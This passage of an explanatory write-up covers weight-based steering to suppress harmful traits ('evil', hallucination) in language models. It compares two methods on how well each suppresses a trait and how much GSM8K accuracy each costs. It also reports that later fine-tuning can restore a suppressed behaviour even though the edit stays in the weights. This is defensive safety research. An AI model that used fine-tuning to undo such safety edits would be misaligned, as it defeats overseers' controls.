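Even when $c$ cancels, subtracting $v$ may damage useful abilities that depend on the same weights. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) compares its own method, TFTV, with a baseline abbreviated as CWS, most likely contrastive weight steering, on traits that include "evil" and hallucination. TFTV finds a direction in the weights without fine-tuning. The researchers subtracted each method's direction for a trait and gave the models prompts designed to bring out that trait.

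CWS suppressed both "evil" and hallucination in a Qwen model slightly better than TFTV did, by at most 0.17 points. But in the worst case for CWS, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.30. This figure appears to be a percentage, which would mean that the model had lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. With TFTV, accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in five of six settings and fell by 5.9 points in the other.

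If two directions suppress a trait about equally well but only one destroys mathematical ability, then the trait can be suppressed without destroying that ability. The comparison may be unfair to CWS, however, because the researchers reused their earlier settings with the sign reversed and didn't tune the coefficient for removal. A smaller coefficient might have suppressed the trait with much less damage.

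The effect of a successful edit may not last either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studies models with a steering direction built permanently into their weights. Later fine-tuning sometimes restored much of the original behaviour, yet it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%, so the models must have regained the behaviour through other weight changes. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore isn't enough to show that a harmful behaviour is still absent, and a defender has to test the model's behaviour again after each round of fine-tuning.
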